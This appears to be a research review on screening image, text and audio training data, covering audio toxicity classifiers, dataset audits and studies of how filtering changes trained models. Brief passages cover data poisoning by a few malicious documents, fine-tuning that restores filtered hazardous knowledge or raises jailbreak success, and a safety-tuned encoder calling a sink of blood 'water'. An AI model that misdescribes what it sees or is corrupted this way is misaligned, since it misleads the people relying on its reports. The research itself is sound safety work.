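Among clips that were toxic only in tone, the ToxiAlert classifier identified 92% of the sarcastic ones and 98% of both the frightening and the sexual ones. The training and test clips came from the same sources, so these high scores may partly reflect quirks of the speech generator that the classifier learned. ToxiAlert was right 86.3% of the time on the simpler question of whether a clip was toxic at all, compared with 85.7% for DeToxy, an older audio classifier that the ToxiAlert team retrained on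 the same data. Yidun, a commercial moderation service, scored 50.5%, about what it would have scored by labeling every clip non-toxic.

The team then tested the systems on 2,035 clips from another dataset. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless clips that the systems let through.

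| System | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| DeToxy, retrained | 67.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 48.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Yidun | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A developer who used ToxiAlert at this setting would discard more than a third of the harmless speech. If 2% of a collection were toxic, only about 4% of what it flagged would be toxic. ToxiAlert may perform somewhat better than these figures suggest, because toxicity in the second dataset is defined by words alone, so a correctly flagged menacing tone counts as a mistake. The general-purpose models in the table are old, and current ones may do much better.

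### Fingerprints and embeddings

Other tools can screen sounds that contain no speech. Audio fingerprinting, the counterpart of perceptual hashing for images, can recognise a recording without identifying what the sounds are. *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training* (2023) describes a search for duplicates among 32,979 BBC recordings and sound effects using Panako, a free program. The search found 3,601 matching pairs. A screener could use the same technique to find known songs, or known illegal recordings if given a list of them. Like image hashing, it would miss new material.

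Embeddings can help find unsuitable clips. *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (2025) adapts an image-auditing method to rank audio clips by how likely they are to be off-topic, near-duplicate or mislabelled, so that a person can check the most likely ones first. This made the review of near-duplicates up to 34 times faster. Existing audio encoders worked better than encoders trained on the small collection under review, so a developer can start with little preparation. However, the method looks for clips that are out of place, and abusive clips would not stand out in a collection that is full of them.

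### What *Sound Check* found in audio datasets

In *Sound Check*, the broadest audit of audio training data, Agnew and colleagues reviewed 149 research papers posted between May 2023 and May 2024 and identified 175 datasets of speech, music and other sounds. More than half appeared in only one paper. Cleaning LAION-5B helped everyone who trained on it afterwards, but no audio collection is as widely used, so the work of screening is harder to share.

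The team chose nine large or popular datasets for closer study and ran a text toxicity classifier over their transcripts. It flagged about 1–3% of each, which added up to hundreds of hours. That is close to the 2.1–4.1% that Mendu and colleagues found in web text, although the two studies used different definitions and tools. The datasets with the most profanity included LibriVox, in which volunteers read old books aloud, and the Free Music Archive. A slur in LibriVox may reflect the novelist's own view or be part of a villain's dialogue, and the classifier would not reliably distinguish the two.

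This part of the audit used the transcribe-then-filter method, so it misses whatever that method misses. It also left out the largest speech collection in the survey, VoxPopuli, which has 400,000 hours of speech from the European Parliament, because people have transcribed only a small fraction of it. Developers training without pairs can use untranscribed speech, so they could still train on VoxPopuli even though the audit didn't check it. Parliamentary debates are probably fairly tame, but other untranscribed collections might contain more harmful speech.

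The researchers also listened to samples and found problems that no toxicity filter would catch. In AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second clips from YouTube, they found children talking to the camera, and many of the videos had fewer than 1,000 views. One clip had the tag "bicycle" because a bicycle was visible in the video, though it couldn't be heard. In labelled unpaired training, a tag like this would lead the model to wrongly associate the sound with photographs of bicycles. Some clips of non-Western music had the tag "funny music".

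### Voices, consent and copyright

A recording identifies its speaker to anyone who knows the voice, even if a screener deletes the speaker's name from the transcript. Agnew and colleagues estimate that the datasets they audited contain the voiceprints of tens of thousands of people, often with metadata that reveals their names. They warn that a model could learn to reproduce these voices, or that a criminal could use the recordings to impersonate someone. Disguising every voice would reduce these risks, but it would make the collection unsuitable for a model that has to learn how people speak.

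Consent is also harder to establish than a licence suggests. LibriVox's terms allow almost any use of its recordings, but a volunteer who read a novel aloud in 2006 was hardly agreeing to voice cloning. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett et al., 2024), the preprint of the audit, recounts a dispute in which OpenAI released a voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's after she had refused to lend her own. A filter that searches for a particular recording would not help in such a case, because a soundalike need not involve any recording of the person.

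Music raises copyright questions more often than speech does. In the preprint, the researchers judged 35% of the 175 datasets potentially infringing, meaning that at least some of the material normally requires a paid licence for anything beyond private listening. The published version gives 33% for music, 20% for speech and 35% for other sounds, which works out at about 27% overall. The researchers based these judgments on documentation and samples, and no court has ruled on most of the datasets. In 2024, record companies sued Udio, a music generator, for allegedly training on their recordings without permission.

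Developers can screen audio by licence when the metadata survive. Six of the nine audited datasets include material whose licence might restrict training or commercial use, and a developer could drop those tracks without listening to them. Fingerprinting is more useful for scraped audio with no metadata, since record companies have copies of the songs they want to find. It might even identify a song playing in the background of a voicemail, if the speaker's voice doesn't drown it out.

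### What one developer disclosed

In *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026), mostly at Apple, trained a model from scratch on text, images and audio. The audio came from two million hours of web recordings transcribed by Whisper, nearly three times the combined length of the datasets in *Sound Check*. The model trained on audio paired with transcripts, so it is not an example of unpaired training, but readers can use the paper to compare how one developer describes its screening of each modality.

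| Data | Named sources | Screening described |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Nemotron-CC, DCLM, parts of the Pile and others, plus licensed and synthetic data | Removal of personal information and of content with licensing problems |
| Images | CC3M, CC12M, COYO and licensed collections | Removal of personal information |
| Audio | None beyond "the web" | Removal of personal information; filters for speech, dialogue, production quality and production complexity |

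The audio row lists the most filters, but the additional ones concern quality. A well-produced podcast full of racial abuse could pass them all. The paper names no filter for abusive, sexual or violent content in any modality. Apple may have used some without reporting them, and several of the text and image collections had been filtered before Apple obtained them. Outsiders can look up how DCLM or CC12M was screened, but they can't do this for the two million hours of audio.

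The paper also does not report how accurate the transcripts were. If Whisper invented text in 1% of half-minute clips, two million hours would contain about 2.4 million clips with invented words. The rate for this collection could be quite different, but any invented words would affect both the model, which learns from the transcripts, and a text filter, which would rely on them.

### Is audio screening weaker, or only less measured?

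Screening speech is almost certainly less effective than screening text. The standard method runs a text filter on an imperfect transcript, so transcription errors add to the filter's own. Classifiers that use the sound can recover some of what the transcript loses, but the best result from Luo and colleagues still missed more than a third of toxic clips, and ToxiAlert's higher recall on unfamiliar data came with a huge number of false positives.

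It is hard to say how much weaker, because many of the tests are small. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *OutSafe-Bench*, a safety test for multimodal chatbots that has 18,000 text prompts and 4,500 images but only 450 audio clips, 170 in Chinese and 280 in English. They attribute the small number of clips to a shortage of mature open audio datasets. If the clips were spread evenly over the test's nine kinds of risk, there would be 50 for each. If a detector found 40 of those 50, its true recall could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The test also converts the audio to text before judging it, so it reveals little about tone or other sounds.

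Larger datasets can have the same problem once researchers divide them by language. In Catalan, the MuTox classifier, working from the sound, found 59% of the 22 toxic clips in one part of the data and 5% of the 43 in another. In Swahili, it found 2% in the first part and 61% in the second. These figures are not a reliable basis for choosing a filter for either language.

A comparison with images is less clear because researchers have tested image detectors on children, nudity and CSAM, but audio detectors mostly on insults, threats and sexual speech. None of the audio tests above includes an error rate for recordings of real assaults. Audio screening for that material is largely unmeasured and could be better or worse than image screening.

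People can fill some of this gap by listening, but it is slow. A reviewer can glance at a photograph in a second but needs half a minute to hear a half-minute clip. Luo and colleagues' annotators spent about 900 hours labelling 93 hours of speech, with at least four people judging each clip. One person would need 228 years without sleep to hear two million hours. A reviewer could instead check a random sample of the clips that a filter had passed. Playing 1,000 half-minute clips would take a little over eight hours. If none of them were harmful, the share of harmful clips still in the collection would probably be below 0.3%, but a collection of two million hours could still contain up to 720,000 of them.

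## What filtering changes in the trained model

A detector can find 94% of its targets and still leave a model able to do what the developer wanted to prevent. The model may learn enough from the missed 6%, or it may recreate the removed content by combining harmless parts. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers have to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare them. Few have done this because it is expensive, and nobody appears to have done it with unpaired multimodal data. The image generators discussed below were trained on captioned images, and the language models were trained on text alone.

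### Image generators that saw fewer children

Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on two captioned collections, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on what remained after filtering to remove pictures of children. The filter, which used images and captions, deleted 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. It missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. About 7% of CC3M shows children, so roughly three-quarters of the images deleted from it did not show children.

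The team tested for images of a child wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. The glasses represent the second concept that a model might combine with "child". Paid raters used a seven-point scale to record how confident they were that each generated image showed a child with glasses.

Filtering lowered their confidence by about two points. But a user can ask a generator for as many images as they like, so the team also calculated how many it would take to get a successful one. If each image succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ images is

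$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With the filtered models, the chance of getting at least one successful image reached 95% after 12 images for CC3M and nine for LAION-Face. The CC3M figure implies that about 22–24% of images succeed. A more systematic search for effective requests reduced the numbers to nine and seven. The filter did change the output, since the children in the filtered models' images looked about 15 on average instead of seven or eight, but it would barely delay anyone determined to get the image.

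The protection was weaker for LAION-Face, the larger collection. Creţu and colleagues expect it to be weaker still for commercial models trained on billions of images, because the same filter would miss more images. That seems likely, but two collections are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differ in subject matter.

Filtering gave no useful protection to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model took only one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered LAION-Face model took no more. In a smaller test, filtering made no detectable difference to whether an adapted model could depict a particular child.

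A better detector might not have helped. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character on request. After further training, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. A cartoon cat is very different from a child, and only one of the researchers judged the images, but the test shows that someone can add a concept to a model later even if the original data contained no examples of it.

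The filter also distorted related concepts. On LAION-Face, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because that collection contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. Both filtered models made mothers look older. The LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. A filter with fewer false positives fixed two of these problems on LAION-Face but led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised pictures of mothers on CC3M. These changes had little effect on a standard measure of image quality because it averages over many subjects.

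These results apply to filtering alone. A company that hosts a generator can also check requests and outputs, so someone who needs a dozen attempts could be caught on any of them. Children wearing glasses are also an imperfect stand-in, because their faces are visible and they are usually clothed. The real combination might be harder or easier for a filtered model to produce.

Removing a broader concept from the training data can work better. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier generator, GLIDE, whose developers removed pictures of people and then could not get it to draw any. The drawback is that few customers would want a generator that can't draw people.

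### Removing unsafe images in general

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested a more common kind of filter, which removes violence, nudity, self-harm and other unsafe images. They trained the same generator on captioned collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 requests, 9,000 of which were attempts to elicit harmful pictures. They assessed both the training images and the generated images with LlavaGuard, the image classifier that Kanjula and colleagues used for their clean-up.

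| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Removing every flagged image from the original collection, 1.2% of which was unsafe, cut unsafe outputs by about a fifth. Only people looking for harmful pictures would notice the difference, because ordinary requests produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the training data.

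A model trained on no flagged images still produced an unsafe picture for one request in six. Unsafe images that the filter missed explain some of this. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image flagged by any of four classifiers, 14.7% of the collection, the rate fell to 13.6%. The remaining unsafe images could not easily account for a rate that high. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model combines harmless elements into harmful scenes. For example, a model that has seen kitchen knives, angry faces and spilled ketchup in separate pictures might well be able to generate a picture of a stabbing.

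Most of the training images came from other image generators, whose developers may already have removed the worst material. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images that had passed the filter did worse, at 23.1%. Further training on a small set of safe real images also undid much of the benefit, raising the 0% model's rate by 8.7 percentage points.

Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of image quality from filtering. This may not conflict with the missing playgrounds and distorted images of mothers, because their filter removed 1.2% of the images, not 27%, and their overall quality scores could miss changes to individual subjects.

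### Removing technical knowledge from text

Text filters have produced more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that contained listed terms in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

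The team tested the models on public exam questions, used as a proxy for knowledge that helps in making biological weapons. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge did not suffer. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

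Filtered models did much better on the forbidden subject when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them in a passage. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely stopped models from using the passage. No combination of defences held up against both further training and a supplied passage. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

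Companies have published little about their own filters. OpenAI has said it filtered an open-weight model's training data for hazardous biology. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the money for experiments like this but "don't really tell you anything." Anthropic published the study by Chen and colleagues five days after the article appeared.

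Its effect was much smaller. Filtering out weapons information lowered a medium-sized model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Filtering did not significantly lower the model's scores on the harmless tests. The unfiltered model barely beat guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

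Chen and colleagues found a good reason not to choose a filter by its detection score alone. The classifier with the highest F1, 96%, needed too much compute to run on the whole collection. The team used one that needed less compute and scored 94%, and tried adding the better one as a second step. The model trained with this two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and thinks these may have differed too much from real web pages.

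Rathi and Radford got stronger results with their token filter for medical text. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the original computing power when medical tokens were removed, and about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both filters worked better on larger models.

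The figure of 7,000 overstates the effect of token filtering, because the method directly interferes with the text prediction used to measure it. But other tests also showed an effect. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It also wrote in one answer that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It lost a little knowledge of biology and kept its knowledge of other subjects.

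The missing knowledge was also harder to restore than knowledge removed after training. A model trained with the tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

### Why facts may stay out longer than pictures

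An image generator trained on pictures of penguins and top hats can draw a penguin in a top hat, even if no training picture showed the two together. But a language model cannot infer the opening hours of a particular bakery in Lyon from text about bread and about the city, so someone has to supply them.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as writing insults. They hypothesize that filters for dangerous biology last because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Filters for toxic text often don't last, on this hypothesis, because an insult requires no special facts and a model can learn to write one from almost anything. They did not study images, but a visual concept that a model can build from common parts seems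 more like an insult than a precise scientific fact.

Dense technical knowledge also has many points of failure. Suppose a task depends on 20 separate facts, and a filtered model has an even chance of knowing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it knows them all is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. Real facts overlap, and a user can look up some of the missing ones, so the true probability would be higher. But the user may not know which of the model's facts are wrong. Someone who generates a dozen pictures can see at a glance which one worked.

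Filters also differ in how easy it is to get the data needed to undo them. Ordinary photographs of children are widely available, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology data they used to attack their models came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They concede that 10,000 steps of training is not much for a determined attacker with suitable data.

This explanation still needs a direct test. The image and text experiments used different models, amounts of data and measures of success, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Some technical knowledge may also be hard to filter out because it is too close to useful knowledge. For example, a model that understands how vaccines work must understand something about viruses. Anthropic warns of this problem with both filtering and GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access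 to a model's dual-use abilities.

### The case for leaving some bad text in

A model that never sees abuse may be bad at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers had to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that produces less of it. Later training reduced the effects of the original data choices but did not eliminate them.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for deliberately adding toxic text to training data. As the toxic share rose from 0% to 20%, models produced more toxic text without correction. But a model trained on 10% toxic text responded better to correction than one trained on clean text. With gentle steering of its internal activity, it produced less toxic text than the alternatives tested. Presumably, correction works better when the model has a clear internal representation of abuse.

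Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering could backfire. They trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a text collection, gave them all standard safety training, and then trained them briefly on school mathematics. Even harmless further training like this can weaken a model's safeguards. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

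| Text used in the original training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the facts but explained the harm. For example, a web page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows. Also marking unsafe passages with a warning tag lowered the rate to about 8%.

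Defenders of filtering can point out that the safest text was also less varied, so the model may have suffered from that as well as from a lack of bad examples. The difference also appeared only after further training on mathematics. Nearly all the harmful requests failed on every model tested right after safety training. Finally, Maini and colleagues measured willingness to comply with harmful requests, a kind of propensity that O'Brien and colleagues would not expect a filter to remove.

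Rathi and Radford tested the objection on medical knowledge by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognize abuse this way, since most insults use ordinary words. Even for medicine the method is crude, because filtered models struggled to tell one medical field from another. In the refusal test, the model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

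Most developers would have to add toxic text deliberately to reach 10%, because Mendu and colleagues found less than half that share in web collections. Leaving a scrape unfiltered is therefore different from what *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* recommends. The benefit also depends on correcting the model after training. A developer who trains an image encoder with unpaired text, discards the text part of the model and releases the encoder may never make that correction, and would then get the harm of the toxic text without the benefit.

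A model can also learn about harm from text written for that purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic examples of good AI behaviour to the training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities, without any obvious need for special filtering. This approach is easier with text than with photographs, because a language model can rewrite a cruel web page as a history lesson but cannot do the same for a photograph of abuse. Illegal images must be removed in any case, since the developer has no right to keep them.

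The objection is stronger for a model intended to detect harm. An encoder trained on strictly filtered images might be a poor basis for a moderation classifier. The simplest solution is to train the detector separately on lawfully held examples and keep those examples out of the general-purpose model's training data.

### How much missed material matters

Creţu and colleagues' filter removed most pictures of children. Their figures imply that it cut the share of such pictures from about 7.1% to 0.6% in CC3M, and from 11.9% to 2.1% in LAION-Face. These cuts were not enough for such a common concept, since around a quarter of the images from models trained on the filtered data still passed as a child with glasses.

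Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters more. They trained one model on a collection of eight million images and another on a collection of one million, with the same 96,000 unsafe images in each. The first model gave 20.6% unsafe outputs and the second gave 26.2%. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the second model also saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition caused the difference, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with a 0.6% unsafe share. The rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share to 1.2% raised it by 1.6 points.

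A filter that removes a fixed fraction of unsafe images should not become less effective merely because more of them remain in a larger collection. It worked equally well at one million and eight million images, though collections of billions could behave differently. The type of image also matters. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that the original unsafe images added. A filter could therefore have high overall recall and still miss the categories that do the most damage.

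The number of images probably matters more for a specific face or a painter's style. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines an "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images a generator needs to imitate such a face or style recognisably. If such a threshold exists, a developer who doubles the size of a scrape without improving the filter could push the number of missed photographs of a person over it.

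In text, a few missed items can matter a lot. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern when they deliberately added errors to their medical labels. The first few errors did the most damage.

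One remedy is to filter more aggressively and accept the loss of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the developer can train a larger model, which learns general subjects well from what remains. The loss can be large. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* reaches 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

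Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates unlabelled dangerous examples. During training, they let examples labelled as dangerous change only a small, dedicated set of weights, and they erase those weights at the end. Unlabelled dangerous examples still tend to change the same weights, because those weights already handle the subject. The researchers tested the method on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. For the same loss of biology knowledge, a model with 254 million weights kept more general knowledge than one trained on filtered data. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. In principle, a developer could reserve weights in the shared part of a multimodal model in the same way, but these experiments used only text.

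Harmful items that filters miss could become more dangerous as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest they tested had only 1.8 billion weights. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that a small number of maliciously written documents can influence a model, however large the rest of the collection. Stray chemistry text is probably less potent than a document designed to corrupt a model, but a scraper can pick up either.

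### Unpaired collections

The text results should carry over best to unpaired systems that include a language model trained to predict text. Removing technical documents would deprive that model of the same facts whether or not it also trains on photographs. The benefit of filtering is less certain for the labelled version of the Unpaired Multimodal Learner, which learns from sentences about each class. Its task never requires recalling a procedure, so exam scores are a poor measure of what it learned from the text.

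Further training should also be able to restore a missing visual concept in an unpaired model, since the new training data would include examples of it. The exact numbers from the image generators apply much less well to unpaired models. Those generators learned from captions which pictures go with the word "child". A generator trained on uncaptioned images would have to get that connection from elsewhere, such as a shared representation, and might follow requests less accurately. Someone might then need more than 12 attempts for that reason, rather than because of the filter.

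Filtering one collection may also fail because the model can learn the concept from another. Friedrich and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they replaced the text encoder in their generator. With no flagged images in the training data, the unsafe rate was 16.6% with an ordinary text encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, an encoder adjusted to avoid unsafe content. When the team instead removed an "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's output, the rate did not fall. The influence of text may be spread more widely than that one direction, or the gap may come from other differences between the encoders.

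Filtered content has more ways to reach a model trained on unpaired data, because text can affect what the model learns about images. If a developer deletes every picture of a subject but keeps detailed descriptions of it, the model may still learn from the descriptions some of what the pictures would have shown. Experiments on transfer between modalities suggest that this learning would be incomplete, and descriptions may convey a thing's category better than its exact appearance. Images can also contain text that a text filter would have removed, such as a photograph of a page of instructions for making a weapon.

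Unpaired text could also repair some of the damage from heavy image filtering. If a filter removes most pictures of playgrounds, harmless sentences about swings and slides might help the model recognise the few that remain. Gupta and colleagues found that text helped most when images were scarce, though they tested classification, not image generation.

Four training runs would separate these effects: one with no filtering, one with only the images filtered, one with only the text filtered, and one with both filtered. If the model trained with only the images filtered still handled the concept better than the one with both filtered, the unfiltered text would be restoring the concept. Audio would need separate runs, since none of the training experiments above included it.

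## Checking across images, text and audio when no pairs exist

A woman might move to another town to get away from a violent ex-husband. A developer's image collection might then include a photograph of her outside her new house, the text collection a parish newsletter that thanks her by name and mentions her street, and the audio collection a radio phone-in where she talks about her garden. Each item would probably pass every filter described so far, but he could use them together to find out where she lives.

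A developer without paired examples can still do part of the checking across modalities that pairs would allow. Researchers have tested most of the tools for other purposes, usually on paired data or on one modality at a time, so the evidence below is indirect.

### Writing the missing captions by machine

A vision-language model can caption every image and a speech recogniser can transcribe every recording, so a single text filter can screen all three collections. The developer should use these captions only for screening, not for training. Otherwise every image would be paired with text, and the model being trained would learn the captioner's mistakes.

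A machine caption is a weaker check than a human one because it comes from the same pixels. Let $H$ be whether an image is harmful, $X$ its pixels and $C$ the machine's caption, and let $I$ measure how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(H;\,X,C) = I(H;\,X)$$

A caption that a machine writes from the image alone would add nothing to what a perfect image detector could already find. A person who was there can add facts that the pixels lack, such as "my son's first swim" or "taken for the doctor". For a photograph of a woman in hiding, a machine might write "a woman by a blue door", which doesn't reveal that she is in hiding.

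Real detectors are far from perfect, so a good captioner can still help as a second image detector. It might mention a child whose face is hidden, which a face detector would miss. Captions are also easy to search when the developer later thinks of something else to look for.

An experiment in *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this method would catch. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described 1,000 unsafe images from each of three sources, and two language models then judged whether each description was harmful. The experiment was meant to measure harmful output, but the same steps would make a caption-based filter.

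| Source of the unsafe images | Descriptions flagged, original image encoder | Descriptions flagged, ShieldCLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 58.6% | 12.5% |
| Web addresses of sexual images | 32.4% | 6.2% |
| SMID, a wider range of disturbing scenes | 8.8% | 2.5% |

Even with the original encoder, a filter applied only to these descriptions would have missed 41% of the images in the best case and 91% in the worst. This version of LLaVA is old, and a developer could get better results by asking a newer model directly about violence, nudity or children. A calm description of a disturbing photograph may also be harmless as text, which would explain some of the misses on SMID.

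The last column shows a less obvious danger. When LLaVA used ShieldCLIP, an image and text encoder trained to steer away from harmful content, it described a sink full of what looked like blood as "a sink filled with water". A chatbot's developer may want that behaviour, but it makes the model useless for screening. Anyone choosing a captioner to screen data should first check that it describes unpleasant images accurately.

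Transcripts have the errors and omissions described earlier. A model that also describes sounds could add "a man speaks quietly and a dog barks", but this description would still come from the same recording.

### Searching a shared space

The second method needs an encoder that already places matching images and text close together, such as CLIP. The screener embeds every item, then embeds a list $Q$ of harmful concepts, written as phrases or taken from known examples. Each item $x$ gets the score

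$$s(x)=\max_{q\in Q}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,q\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is its embedding. The screener reviews the highest-scoring items in each collection. Adding a new concept takes one more embedding and a fast comparison, with no need to process the images again. Images in such spaces tend to lie closer to other images than to any text, so each modality needs its own cut-off. Audio needs an encoder trained to share the space too.

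The aligned encoder has to come from someone who had paired data to train it. Methods that align separate encoders without pairs are still too coarse, since the best of those described earlier identified the correct class only about a fifth of the time.

Poppi and colleagues tested this kind of search with ordinary CLIP, using captions describing unsafe scenes as queries. The top result was an unsafe image for 95.2% of the queries when the pool contained images generated from those same captions, but for only 48–57% when the pool instead mixed unsafe images from the three sources above with safe web images. The second test is closer to the unpaired case because nobody had written the captions for those images.

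Both rates depend on how many safe images are in the pool and would be much lower if only one image in a million were unsafe. They measure whether the top result was unsafe, not how many unsafe images the search missed.

This search inherits the encoder's errors. If CLIP places an abusive photograph near "family holiday", no query about abuse will bring it to the top. LAION had this problem when it relied on CLIP for several checks. Safety-tuned encoders are even worse for this search. With ShieldCLIP, the top result was unsafe for at most 0.3% of the queries on the three real image sources. A developer who adopts such an encoder should keep the original one for screening.

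### Borrowing a report from another patient

Developers already use this kind of search to match unpaired medical data. Karimian, Avanzato and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-IT*, wanted pathology reports to improve classifiers of tissue images that had no reports. They took reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, and embedded reports and images with Conch, a model trained on pairs of tissue images and text. Each image then got the report with the highest cosine similarity:

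$$j^*(i)=\arg\max_j\ \cos(v_i,\,t_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ is the embedding of report $j$. The classifier learned from the matched reports during training but needed only images afterwards.

Accuracy, averaged over six image encoders, rose by 2.87 percentage points on the largest set of breast-tissue images and by 1.37 on a small one. On colorectal tissue it rose by about 0.8 points according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 0.65. Accuracy fell in three of the 18 combinations of encoder and dataset. Matched reports can evidently carry useful information, but the team did not test whether they help find harmful or unsuitable images.

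Reports matched to images this way would be a poor substitute for captions in screening. The later conference version of *CLIP-IT* calls the matches "pseudo-pairs", which share clinical meaning without describing the same tissue. A report about one woman's tumour can't show whether another woman agreed to the use of her scan. The matching formula also always returns a report, even if none fits.

The classifier also doesn't seem to depend on the details in the reports. In one test, randomly deleting 30% of their words lowered accuracy only from 95.49% to 95.39%. A mistake in a single sentence might therefore do little damage, but a match that depends on so little detail is also weak evidence about any particular image.

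The formula can match thousands of images to the same report, so a badly mistaken report could affect all of them. A screener could count how many images are matched to each report and start with the reports that have the most.

### One policy for every collection

When separate teams screen the images, text and audio, they may apply different standards. A developer can reduce this inconsistency by writing one policy and having a model that accepts all three types of data apply it.

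The policy still has to produce a separate verdict for each item. Poppi and colleagues generated captions about harmful subjects, then images from those captions. In 38.9% of the pairs, their classifiers labeled one half safe and the other unsafe. For example, a caption about fraud might produce a picture of an ordinary office. A rule against "content about fraud" would therefore make sense for text but be nearly impossible to apply to photographs.

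Guard models that accept every modality are new. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers then trained them further on examples they got right only some of the time, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising overly long reasoning when the verdict was correct.

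The table compares the larger model with Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model with about 30 billion weights. The numbers are F1 scores on tests of whether a user's input is harmful.

| Test data | GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion weights | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 76.9 |
| Images, some with text | 92.4 | 47.4 |
| Video, some with text | 81.2 | 45.4 |
| Audio, some with text | 86.0 | 83.6 |
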